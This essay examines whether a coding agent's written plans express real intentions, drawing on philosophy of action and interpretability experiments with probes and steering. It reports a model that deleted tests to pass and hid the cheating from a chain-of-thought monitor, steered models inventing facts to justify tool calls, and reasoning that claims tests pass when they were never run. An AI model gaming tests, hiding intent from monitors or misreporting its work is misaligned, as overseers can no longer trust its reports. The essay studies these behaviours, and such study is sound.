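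Sceptics about written plans make three claims that are easily confused. The *early-choice* claim is that the model decides what to do before it writes the plan, which then rationalises the choice. The *residue* claim is that plans are left over from training and no longer have any function. The *no-author* claim is that the plan can't belong to anyone, because a model only continues a text by sampling, or plays a character. Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. All three assume that narrating an action differs from intending it, which the philosopher David Velleman disputes.

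### A choice made before the words

Suppose the coding agent has read the bug report, and its activations already favour one of two equally good testing tools. The agent writes that it will use that tool because the tool is easier to set up, although ease of setup had no influence on the choice. The plan predicts the agent's action correctly but gives an invented reason for it. The plan could also predict the action wrongly, if the activations favoured patching the bug immediately and the agent wrote that it would start with a failing test only because careful programmers usually do.

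Something similar may happen when reasoning models appear to change their minds, writing "Wait" or "Actually" and trying another approach. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that the change of course is determined before the model writes that word. When the researchers removed the internal signal behind these changes, models backtracked about half as often and got just as many answers right. The timing supports the early-choice version, at least for decisions about what to write next. A plan covers steps that may come many tool calls later, and it is harder to show that those were chosen early.

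The early-choice version still allows the model to have intentions. Bratman's traveller decides to fly home on Sunday and tells a friend afterwards, and the intention was real before he mentioned it. If a model's activations encode a choice to skip the test, and this state goes on to guide what the model does, then the model arguably has an intention to skip the test, held in its activations rather than in its written plan. A plan that includes the test would misreport that intention and mislead a user who relied on it.

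Before the first word of the plan, a model's activations depend entirely on the text so far, so any hidden choice already present in them must be the same in every run that starts from that text. If the agent uses one testing tool in half of the runs and the other in the rest, its activations had not determined the choice beforehand. The early-choice version is therefore most plausible when a model strongly tends to act in one way, and least plausible when it is equally likely to choose either option.

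### Reasoning left over from training

Developers turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model largely through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains how this training could preserve reasoning that does nothing.

The model makes many attempts at a task, each consisting of some reasoning followed by an answer or action. A program scores every attempt, for instance by whether the tests pass. Training then makes what the model wrote in high-scoring attempts more probable, and what it wrote in low-scoring attempts less probable. In the simplest form of the method, the change to the model's parameters θ after one attempt is proportional to

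(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log P(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where R is the attempt's score, b is the average score, c is the task and xₜ is the word the model wrote at position t. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that word more probable. Every word in the attempt has the same multiplier, R − b, whether it helped, did nothing or did slight harm.

In an invented example, a model makes 200 attempts at fixing bugs. Of the 100 that begin with a plan mentioning a failing test, 60 succeed, compared with 40 of the 100 that begin without one. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the average score is 0.5, so the multiplier for the planned attempts averages +0.1 and the plan becomes more common. But the planned attempts may have done better only because the model also tended to read the module more carefully in them. If so, training strengthens the careful reading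 too, and eventually the model reads carefully with or without a plan and succeeds 95% of the time either way. The average multiplier for the plan is then zero. Since training doesn't penalize the extra words, the model keeps writing plans about as often as it did when the success rates became equal.

The post's main example is a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to judge loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants, and the model learned to apply the rule while writing reasoning about other things. If this reasoning had no effect on its decisions, the model should decide much the same way without it. Arditi tested this by forcing the trained model to give its recommendation immediately. The model followed the rule in 99.5% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 73.6% when it couldn't under the original instructions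 and 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

The post attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had never had to answer without reasoning first. That may be right, but if guessing would be right about half the time, the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the reasoning did nothing, only that a model can manage much of a task without reasoning that looks essential.

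Other rules in the same experiments fit the account better. When the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, an untrained model that mentioned income usually drew the right conclusion, so mentioning it was correlated with reward. When the rule was reversed, a model that mentioned income usually drew the wrong conclusion. In general, training made the model mention the relevant attribute more often if using it was correlated with correct answers at the start of training, and less often if it was correlated with wrong ones.

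An experiment by the AI company OpenAI comes closer to written plans. Its researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on by deleting the tests. When training rewarded only the outcome, the model wrote briefly that it would delete the tests and then did so. When a monitor also penalised any mention of cheating, the model wrote a long and apparently genuine attempt at the problem, ended with a vague phrase about adapting the test, and deleted the tests anyway. OpenAI's post about the experiment suggests that the long attempt was left over from early training and that later training never removed it, though it could also be read as a cover story. Early in training, long attempts that failed sometimes ended in cheating, and those that didn't mention the cheating kept their reward. The post presents this explanation as speculation, and nobody has traced the reasoning through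 training to check it.

Several other findings weaken the presumption that reasoning text does what it appears to do. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) separates the cumulative effect of the reasoning on the final answer from whether a verifier could reach a clear answer by reading it, and finds that rewarding correct answers guarantees neither. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, models including R1 and QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving coherent answers. These results don't all support the residue version, because text can be useful to a model for reasons other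 than its meaning. Dots, for example, may give the model room for more computation. But if a plan helped only in that way, its content would not be guiding anything.

A commenter on the forum post guessed that a length penalty would remove most idle reasoning, and the post's author agreed that it probably would. The account also assumes that the model has learned to do the task without writing out its reasoning. This is plausible for a yes-or-no decision about a loan, but less plausible for an agent that has to keep track of which of six files it still has to change after forty tool calls. A written plan would help such an agent succeed, so training would favour plans that it actually uses.

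### Nobody's plan

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose thinking of a dialogue agent as playing a character. They compare it to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part, because it doesn't commit to one character in advance. Many characters would fit what the agent has written so far, and every new sentence rules some out.

The game of twenty questions illustrates this view. A person asks the agent to think of an object and then tries to guess it. On this account, the agent doesn't choose an object. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and it names an object only when the person gives up. If the person then regenerates that last reply, the agent will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. A player who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one each time.

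On this view, the coding agent writes "I will write a failing test first" because it is playing a careful engineer, and a careful engineer would say that. If its response were sampled again, it might write something else. Shanahan and his co-authors think it makes little sense to speak literally of the agent's beliefs or intentions, although the agent can play characters who have them.

However, twenty questions is a bad model of a reasoning model's plan. As they mention in a footnote, an agent could easily overcome the problem by recording its object in a monologue hidden from the user, and a chain of thought is such a monologue. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tests how much difference a record makes. When the context contained a secret choice, such as "index 8", that choice received about 99.9% of the model's answer probability. In a separate test, two models were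 asked for the value behind the index, and they gave the right one in all 160 cases. When the researchers instead sampled the choice and put the result in the context, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of continuations.

A written plan can therefore settle something that was open before the model wrote it. The same experiments give less reason to trust the explanations that come with the plan. If the context had contained a reason from the beginning, the model gave that reason, but if sampling had made the choice, the model gave an explanation that fitted whichever option was chosen. So a plan that records only the choice preserves it, but the model may have to invent the reason later.

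A defender of the role-play account can accept this and say that the character now has a plan but the model still doesn't. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that role-play normally presupposes a player. An improviser's character sounds angry because the improviser intends him to. If there is no real agent behind the model's character, it is unclear why treating the character as having beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour so well. One possible answer is that the text resembles exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which several people each add to a composition while seeing only a fragment of it, and the result makes sense although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this fits early models and models without further training, but fits current assistants less well, since they keep a consistent character while taking in new information and using tools. Shanahan's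 group had also said that their account mainly concerned models before reinforcement learning, and that the effect of such training on it was unclear.

Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues more directly that models, explicitly including reasoning models, have no commitments. The paper is about moral responsibility, which Keshet thinks requires an agent that can commit itself. Such an agent must be able to take its actions as its own, and its thoughts must be about things for the agent itself, not only for whoever interprets them. A thermometer's display of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Someone who intends to keep a promise, by contrast, can recognise that they have failed and own up to it. On this view, the coding agent's plan is like the thermometer's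 display, because it is about a failing test only for the programmer who reads it.

Keshet argues that random sampling makes the output vary without giving it an author. Keshet also argues that generating several lines of reasoning and selecting one doesn't help, because the selection is based on likelihood, consistency or an external score, none of which the model recognises as a reason.

The argument about sampling proves less than the title suggests. Software can remove chance by always taking the most probable word, but this would not make the model any more of an author in Keshet's sense. A person who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good hotels can still be fully committed to the winner, because intention depends on how the person treats the result. Keshet also describes training as predicting human text without sampling. This is true of the first stage but not of reinforcement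 learning, where a model learns from attempts it sampled itself. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the general mistake of inferring that models only predict text from the fact that they first learn by predicting it.

Keshet's requirement that thoughts have meaning for the thinker does not depend on either of these points. Keshet replies to functionalists that even the right pattern of causes and effects would not make a system's states meaningful to it. This disagreement is about what a mind is, and measuring how closely agents follow plans will not resolve it.

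### What to look for

With a few additions, the experiment with the two testing tools can help tell the three versions apart.

| Experiment | Early choice | Residue | No author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the activations before the plan | They already show which tool the agent will use | They need not show it | They show only how likely each tool is |
| Replace the tool's name in the plan | The agent goes back to the original tool | The agent uses whichever tool it would have used anyway | The agent uses the new tool |
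| Delete the plan | The agent uses the same tool | Its behaviour hardly changes | The choice is open again |
| Draw the agent into a different role | The choice should survive | Its habits should mostly survive | The plan may lapse with the character |

Deleting the plan does not show whether the model chose its actions before writing the plan or whether the plan is a leftover habit from training. To tell these apart, researchers also need to probe the model's activations or compare models with different training. If plans are a leftover habit, a model trained with a length penalty should write much shorter plans and do just as well.

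The no-author version makes nearly the opposite prediction about the plan's effects. A continuation depends on the text before it, so an agent that only continues its context should readily follow an edited plan. Such a plan helps produce the action, which makes it more like a script than narration, and the claim is that nobody has adopted the script as an intention. Replacing the tool's name therefore can't distinguish this version from the view that the plan is an intention. The change of role is more informative, since an intention should not disappear because of something unrelated to the reasons for it.

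*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) tests whether models treat their own words differently from those of others. A model could revise an earlier answer, which was either displayed or hidden. It tended to stick with the answer when it was its own. When told that another model had given the answer, it changed the answer 33.2% of the time with it displayed and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. The stated source of an answer therefore affects what the model does. This rules out a crude version of the no-author view, on which text in the context has the same force whoever wrote it. A defender of a subtler version would say that people defend their own answers and the model is playing a person.

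### People also explain choices they did not make

If choosing early and inventing reasons were enough to make a plan mere narration, much of what people say about themselves would be narration too. Two lines of research on people are relevant here.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the picture they had chosen and asked them to explain why. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other picture instead. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited viewing time and faces that were not very similar, they caught no more than 27%. Counting everything participants said afterwards raised the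 overall figure to at most 26%.

The participants then explained why they had chosen the face in front of them. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so those features could not have been the reasons for the original choice. Others described the face the participant had really picked, for instance praising a smile when the picture showed a solemn woman. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

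Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are as blind as this suggests. In two computer experiments with 64 people in all, they swapped eight pictures per person and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps even when participants said nothing. Afterward, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. From the answers, the researchers estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they had not reported. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

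That estimate depends heavily on the pictures. With colour photographs of varied scenes, participants later identified 115 of 138 unreported swaps, but with black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original study, they identified only 20 of 68. They may have guessed some of these. The original result therefore looks exaggerated but not refuted. People also gave false reasons even when they knew about the swap, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of what caused a choice in people as well as in models. Of the ten participants in the first experiment who never reported a swap, eight said that they had offered reasons for choosing the picture they had not chosen.

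The other line of research concerns timing. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to press a left or right button whenever they liked. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes how letters streamed past on a screen and participants reported which letter they had seen when they decided. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the button from patterns of brain activity. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that the classifier, using activity at the very front of the brain, was right 55–60% of the time as early as seven seconds before people reported deciding. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) repeated the design with a more powerful scanner. A related study, summarised in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, extended the method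 to choices between two arithmetical operations.

Guessing would be right half the time, so the classifier gained at most ten correct predictions in every hundred. Early activity that made one button slightly more likely, without determining the choice, would produce this result. *Free will debates* makes the related point that activity before awareness need not be an unconscious decision to move. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* considers choices between options that seem equally good. Its author had objected that earlier experiments might show only what causes people to decide, not what causes them to choose one option over the other. Haynes's design avoids that objection because the classifier predicts which button people press, but the paper argues that the results still give no good reason to think that earlier brain activity determines such choices. The timing also depends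 on people's reports of when they decided, which may be inaccurate.

These studies are a good reply to a hasty inference from the early-choice version. An internal state can precede and predict the words without showing that the model has no intention, or even that the words have no further effect. People may lean towards an option before they are aware of choosing it and still rely on the decision afterwards. But the studies tested button presses rather than plans made days ahead, and a classifier that is right 60% of the time does not show that a choice is fixed in advance. The case for narration would be much stronger than any made about people if researchers could predict an agent's whole course of action from its activations before it wrote a plan, and found that no change to the plan made any difference.

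The comparison with people helps less against the residue version. People also say things that have no effect on what they do, but a person can remember to book a train tonight without having mentioned it to anyone, even if they are bad at explaining their own actions. If a model's written plan has no effect on its later actions, researchers still have to find another state that carries the commitment from planning to action.

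The comparison with humans helps least against the version of this view that says the plan has no author. The people in the face experiment gave false reasons for their choices, but nobody doubts that they had made choices. Only one part of Keshet's case has a close human parallel, and that is the inference that a model has no reasons because its mechanism can be described. Shevlin points out that a complete account of how something processes information doesn't exclude a psychological account of it. If it did, neuroscience would have shown that humans have no beliefs. This removes an argument against attributing intentions to models but doesn't provide one in favour.

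## The view that narrating can be a way of intending

Velleman (2020) points out in *Self to Self* that people pottering about an office at the end of the day often say "I'm going home" when they were not yet about to leave, because saying it will prompt them to go. On his account, intending is a kind of narrating. An intention describes what someone is going to do, and the description comes true partly because they have given it. Sceptics about written plans, by contrast, distinguish narrating an action from intending it.

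### A robot called Gilbert

Velleman develops this idea in "The Self as Narrator", a reply to Daniel Dennett. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compares the self to an object's centre of gravity, which is useful in physics although it is not a physical part of the object. In Dennett's view, a human brain produces a running autobiography, and the self is its central character, no more its real author than Ishmael is the author of *Moby-Dick*.

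To show that such a story doesn't require a self, Dennett imagines a robot that turns whatever happens to it into a novel about someone called Gilbert. If a person hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit with one too. If the robot gets locked in a closet, it calls for help and later writes a thank-you note to whoever let it out. Dennett stipulates that the robot isn't conscious and doesn't know what it is doing, and its story follows events without influencing them.

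Velleman thinks a robot clever enough to write the note could also say "I'm going into the closet, don't lock the door" before it went in. It would then have to go in, because otherwise it might get stuck somewhere else while people searched the closet. Such a robot keeps its story consistent with its life both by reporting what it has done and by doing what it has said. If it can also describe causes, it can add that it is going into the closet partly because it has just said so.

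One of Dennett's own examples supports this view. He discusses patients who seem to have several personalities, and suggests that different parts of the brain take turns controlling speech. That would explain why a patient's words change, but not why her posture, gait and handwriting change with them. If the brain is like a termite colony, as he also suggests, with many parts working independently, one part could move the feet while another produced an unrelated story. Velleman explains the match by proposing that patients act out whichever story they are telling. His explanation doesn't require the personalities to be genuine, since even a patient who made them up with an eager therapist went on to behave accordingly.

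### How the story decides what happens

Suppose two programs in the robot are competing for control of its wheels. One would send it to the supply closet for batteries and the other to the library for a book. Another component, the narrative module, continues the story and must keep it coherent and true to the facts.

Because the robot tends to do what it has said it will do, the module can write "I'm heading for the library" or "I'm heading for the supply closet" and be right either way. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, presents this as the heart of Velleman's account of freedom, on which an agent can correctly make any one of several incompatible predictions. Since either prediction would be true if written, the module chooses the one that better continues the story, given the robot's circumstances and the programs at work in it. If neither is better, it records more detail until one is. Once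 it has written "I'm heading for the library", the robot's tendency to do what it has said adds to the pull of the library program, and the robot goes there.

Velleman thinks the module has then made a decision, and that the considerations it used were reasons. An action can't count as coherent with the story only because the robot had reason to do it, since that would make the explanation circular. So he starts from causal explanation, and says an action makes sense if the robot's programs, or a person's motives, would explain it well.

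The story can decide what the robot does only when its other motives are closely balanced. If the batteries are nearly flat, the robot may go to the closet whatever it has said, and Velleman treats the human equivalent as weakness of will. Sometimes a person's other motives are strong enough to send them home whatever they say, and then "I'm leaving" is the only true thing they can say about what they will do next.

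A prediction can bring itself about without being an intention. An insomniac may believe that he will stay awake and realise that this belief is keeping him awake, without intending to stay awake. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, uses this case to explain why Velleman defines intentions as self-fulfilling expectations "motivated by a desire for their fulfillment, and that represent themselves as such". An intending agent wants the prediction to come true and understands that making it will help bring this about.

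Velleman writes in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* that agents want to know what they are doing, and that they achieve this mainly by knowing shortly beforehand what they will do. Someone who decides on an action and then performs it doesn't have to observe themselves to find out what they are doing. The same motive appears in his earlier book *Practical Reflection* (1989). Its publisher, CSLI Publications, summarises the book as saying that the thing to do is the thing that would make sense. *Velleman's spandrel* describes how he later derived the will from two simpler features, curiosity and self-awareness. A curious creature wants to understand its surroundings, and a self-aware one realises that it is part of them. A creature with both tries to make sense of its own behaviour, and can do so by behaving in ways it already understands.

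Whether people have such a motive is an empirical question. Velleman cites research in which the share of people who predicted they would vote was much higher than average turnout, and those who predicted it did vote at a higher rate than average. He thinks some of them voted because they had predicted it, though they could also have been keener to vote in the first place. He also discusses the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who in 1945 described students who did well in harder subjects but kept misspelling words despite years of tutoring. Lecky thought they had come to define themselves as poor spellers and were acting consistently with that definition. Velleman thinks this is overstated, and admits that the evidence for his own version is indirect. He adds that even if people don't work this way, his arguments would show how an agent could, which may be enough for applying the account to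 language models.

### Whether an intention can be a belief

Bratman, whose planning theory treats intentions as distinct from beliefs, gave this approach its usual name, cognitivism. In *Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Bratman (1999) applies the label to two of Velleman's claims: that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning, and that intentions are a kind of belief. Others accept only part of this, such as the claim that intending to do something involves believing one will do it.

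The philosopher Rae Langton doubts that anyone could form such a belief. Holton illustrates the worry with a box containing a card whose colour is whatever you believe it to be. Any belief about the colour would be true, but before you have one, nothing supports red over blue, so it is hard to see how you could come to believe either.

In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler argue that an intention is a belief about what one will do, held because the action seems worthwhile rather than because evidence makes it likely. Anscombe distinguished intentions from forecasts in much the same way. Their version of cognitivism avoids the problem because it doesn't treat an intention as merely a self-fulfilling belief. It also explains how people ordinarily answer questions about their own future. A man asked whether he will be at a wedding considers the cost and whether he would enjoy it,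 rather than estimating the likelihood from his record of attending weddings.

In Bratman's best-known objection, he may intend to stop at a bookstore on his way home and yet doubt that he will, because he tends to go onto autopilot once he is on his bicycle. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that his intention and his belief are incomplete in the same way. He intends to stop, and believes that he will, provided that he doesn't lapse. This reply matches the belief to the intention, but with enough provisos of this kind, a person could count as believing in their own success while expecting to fail nearly every time. Marušić and Schwenkler point out, though, that someone with serious doubts will hedge when asked and will avoid arrangements that depend on success, as one would expect if the intention were partial.

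Bratman also objects that cognitivists cannot distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. A woman who flies to Paris believes that she will get there and that the flight will add to global warming, but she intends only to get there. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that her belief about global warming is based on evidence about aircraft and plays no part in her reasoning about how to achieve her ends. This seems right, and it means that whether a belief is an intention depends mostly on the reasoning behind it.

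They then use Bratman's own demand that intentions be consistent with beliefs against him. Nobody makes that demand of imagination, since one can imagine rain while believing the sun is out. They conclude that intentions, like beliefs, are subject to a standard of truth. But Bratman can instead explain the demand by saying that an agent whose plans conflict with the facts, or with each other, will govern itself badly. The dispute is unresolved and may be partly verbal, as they half concede.

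### A system that continues text

A reasoning model is very well suited to acting on the story it tells. A coding agent writes its plan and its commands by the same process, whereas Gilbert's robot needs a special disposition to connect what it says to how it moves.

For illustration, suppose that writing "I will now run the tests" multiplies the odds of running them next by 20:

odds(run tests | context, sentence) = 20 × odds(run tests | context)

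If the agent was equally likely to run them or not, the probability rises from 50% to about 95%. If it would have run them 99% of the time anyway, the sentence makes almost no difference. If it had only a 1% chance of running them, perhaps because everything in the context points towards finishing quickly, the chance rises to about 17%, so it usually won't run them even after saying it will. These are Velleman's three cases: the story that tips the balance, the redundant announcement and weakness of will. Real sentences won't all have the same multiplier, and experiments will have to establish whether they have one above 1.

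*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why text might affect a model this way. A large body of text contradicts itself, but most single documents are fairly consistent because each had an author with particular beliefs and aims. Working out what sort of author wrote the beginning of a document therefore helps a model predict the rest.

Andreas tested this on a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed everything in both. A small network trained on 10,000 of their articles, with no labels showing who wrote each one. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second and 36% fitted only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the initial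 state to the average for the first kind, 89% of the statements that followed were ones such an author would make.

Larger models show a similar effect with aims. In one study that Andreas reviews, models answered questions about common misconceptions. About 38% of their answers were truthful with a standard prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to be truthful, and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. As in the role-play account, the author that the models inferred from the text shaped what they wrote next, though they had not started out committed to any author.

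If the coding agent writes "I will write a failing test first," its author is likely to be someone methodical, and methodical people write the test. The sentence describes a future action and helps produce it, so there is a reasonable case that a written plan meets the "self-fulfilling" part of Velleman's definition. Velleman also holds that people tell themselves many short, disconnected stories, some about things as small as eating a meal or answering the phone, so a model that forgets everything after the session could still have a story of the right kind.

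The rest of the definition is harder to meet. On Andreas's account, the sentence affects what follows by serving as evidence of who is writing, and a sentence predicting a bad outcome does this equally well. If the agent writes "I always lose track of the tests", it may become more likely to lose track of them, since that is how such stories continue. Like the insomniac, it would then have made a self-fulfilling prediction without intending the outcome. Coherence can also work against a plan. An agent whose context already contains three abandoned plans might continue most coherently by abandoning a fourth, like Lecky's students with their spelling.

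According to Velleman, the human case avoids this problem because people want to understand themselves and so want their announcements to come true. It isn't clear that a model has any such desire. In the first stage of training, the text it predicts is already fixed, so it never does better by making a prediction come true, even though predicting text may look like curiosity. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, could reward a tendency to carry out plans, if agents that do so finish more tasks. But the reward is for finishing the task, and an agent that carried out its plans for that reason alone would have no need to understand itself.

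The cognitivism of Marušić and Schwenkler does not require a motive of self-understanding. It requires only that the agent believe it will write the test, and that it believe this because writing the test seems worthwhile. The agent's stated reason, that a test which fails now will show whether the patch works, is of the right kind. But the agent still has to believe that it will write the test, and to believe it for that reason rather than add the reason afterwards.

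Another objection is that the story a model narrates may not be its own. A person who finds a stranger's diary doesn't keep the appointments in it, but a language model will continue a stranger's story as fluently as its own. The network in the encyclopedia experiment wrote as any of the three kinds of author, depending on its starting state. Andreas therefore denies that the network as a whole is an agent with something to communicate. A defender can again treat each session as a separate agent, and add that "I" in a coding session refers to the thing whose commands the harness executes. That reply would be stronger if models treated plans inserted by others differently from their own, which experiments could test.

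"All tests pass" is a coherent continuation of "I will now run the tests" even if the agent has not run them. This difficulty does not arise in the robot's trip to the library. A system that aimed only at coherent text could keep its story coherent by misreporting what it did. Velleman's narrator must also keep the story true. If the narrator announced a commitment and its conduct doesn't match, it has to correct the conduct, as Anscombe's shopper does.

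The view therefore makes several predictions that could fail. If removing or changing plans left the actions as they were, the self-fulfilling part would be false of models, and the rest of the account could not make up for that. If "another engineer would run the tests now" raised the chance of running them as much as "I will run the tests now", the effect would come from mentioning tests, not from telling a story about oneself. Pessimistic forecasts should also affect the agent's actions less than plans do, because an agent that wants to finish the task has a reason to resist them. Finally, an experimenter could copy the context just after the plan and ask, in the copy, whether the finished project will contain a new test. A cognitivist should expect the answer to agree with the plan or to contain the same doubts. If the agent plans the test without reservations but predicts in the copy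 that it will skip it, then it does not believe its own story.

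## Whether the written words cause the action

A match between plan and action is not enough to show that the plan guided the action, so researchers have to read the model's internal state, or change something and see whether the action changes too. They have four main methods, and some results seem to conflict only because these methods measure different things.

### Probes, steering, resampling and transplants

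A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. For the coding agent, a researcher could record the activations just after the bug report in several hundred runs, label each run by whether the agent later wrote a test, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new runs, the activations contained information about the later action. But the model may not have used that information, and the probe may have found something other than a decision. If agents usually write tests for crashes and rarely for typos, a probe that only detects crash reports will seem to detect decisions. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

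*Steering* changes the activations. In the usual recipe, v is the average activation in runs that ended one way minus the average in runs that ended the other way, and the researcher replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If this changes the action far more often than adding a random vector of the same size, the direction v has some causal influence. But if the steering stays on while the model writes its reasoning, it can change the reasoning as well, and the altered reasoning may be what changes the action.

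*Resampling* leaves the model alone and restarts it many times from the same partial text, to see how often each outcome follows. Let h now be the text so far, a an action and s a possible next sentence. Then

P(a | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(a | h, s)

so the probability of the action at this point is an average over the sentences the model might write next. Comparing the outcomes after different sentences works like a randomised trial. Every run starts from the same h, so only chance determines which sentence comes next. If the agent writes more tests after one sentence than after another, the sentence made the difference.

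The equation also implies that if an action is almost certain given h, it stays almost certain after almost anything the model is likely to write next. A sentence the model would hardly ever write could still change the action, but resampling will miss it. In a *text transplant*, the researcher tests such sentences by pasting in reasoning from another run, or a sentence written for the purpose, and observing the action. Transplants therefore show how much text can change an action, which may be more than the model's own text normally does.

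### Decisions readable before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for an early choice. It studies whether a reasoning model calls a tool, such as a weather service, or responds without one. The main experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, in which the available tools only sometimes fit the user's request.

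A probe given only the activations from just before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The early prediction agreed with a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the late probe matched the model's actual decision almost perfectly, so the early prediction was wrong in a minority of cases, possibly close to a fifth.

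The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. For each direction they used 100 requests on which the unsteered model had done the opposite. At the strongest setting, the decision flipped this often:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
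| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped nothing, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction.

The reasoning usually changed to support the new action. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same limitation, guessed at what the user might want and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses and agreed on how to classify 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool. In 53 of these, the steered response invented facts, values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

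Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the steering both while the model read the request and while it wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate a decision made before the reasoning. The results look like a choice followed by a rationalisation, as the early-choice version of the narration view predicts. But the vector may instead have pushed the model towards inventing a reason, which then led to the tool call.

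One comparison in the same experiments suggests that the written reasoning carried part of the effect. The strongest steering induced a tool call in 62% of When2Call cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, and in 29% when it ran without reasoning. If steering overwrote a decision the model had already made, it should work about as well without reasoning. However, a model that reasons also generates many more words while being steered, which could produce the same difference.

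Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked more closely at how steering a model's activations changes its answer. They steered five models that had been trained to follow instructions, but not to reason at length, towards wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. Sometimes the model invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and the wrong answer followed from it. In other cases it stated correct premises but drew a conclusion that contradicted them. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" to be implausible.

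In cases like the limes, the written argument can't have changed the answer. But the steering was still on while the model wrote its answer, so it may have biased the answer directly. Cox and his co-authors acknowledge this and don't claim to have altered a belief that existed before the reasoning.

Cox and colleagues also tried the method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. On most tasks the probes predicted its answers much less well than they predicted the other models' answers. The AUROC exceeded 0.9 on questions about anachronisms, but even there steering flipped hardly more answers than a random vector did. They suggest that a reasoning model's answer may depend more on what it has written, because training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. However, Esakkiraja's team steered two reasoning models, and other researchers have since used a different steering vector to change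 some of GPT-OSS 20B's behaviours, so it would be premature to conclude that reasoning models resist steering in general.

### Decisions that form along the way

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found very different results with probes. It studied Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a conversation among several people. Speaking was useful if, for example, the group had accepted a wrong date. The model reasoned and then gave its decision.

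A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.631. A probe on the model's activations before the reasoning began did hardly better, at 0.664. Probe scores were still between 0.64 and 0.68 three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. The method can detect an early decision when there is one, because a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997 on a version of the same model trained to decide without reasoning.

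By the end of the reasoning, however, the model has often written its conclusion, so a probe at that point may only be detecting what the text already states. The measurements also cover only four points in the reasoning and 196 examples. When Mendi and Bent used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, they found a modest early signal beyond what the text alone predicted.

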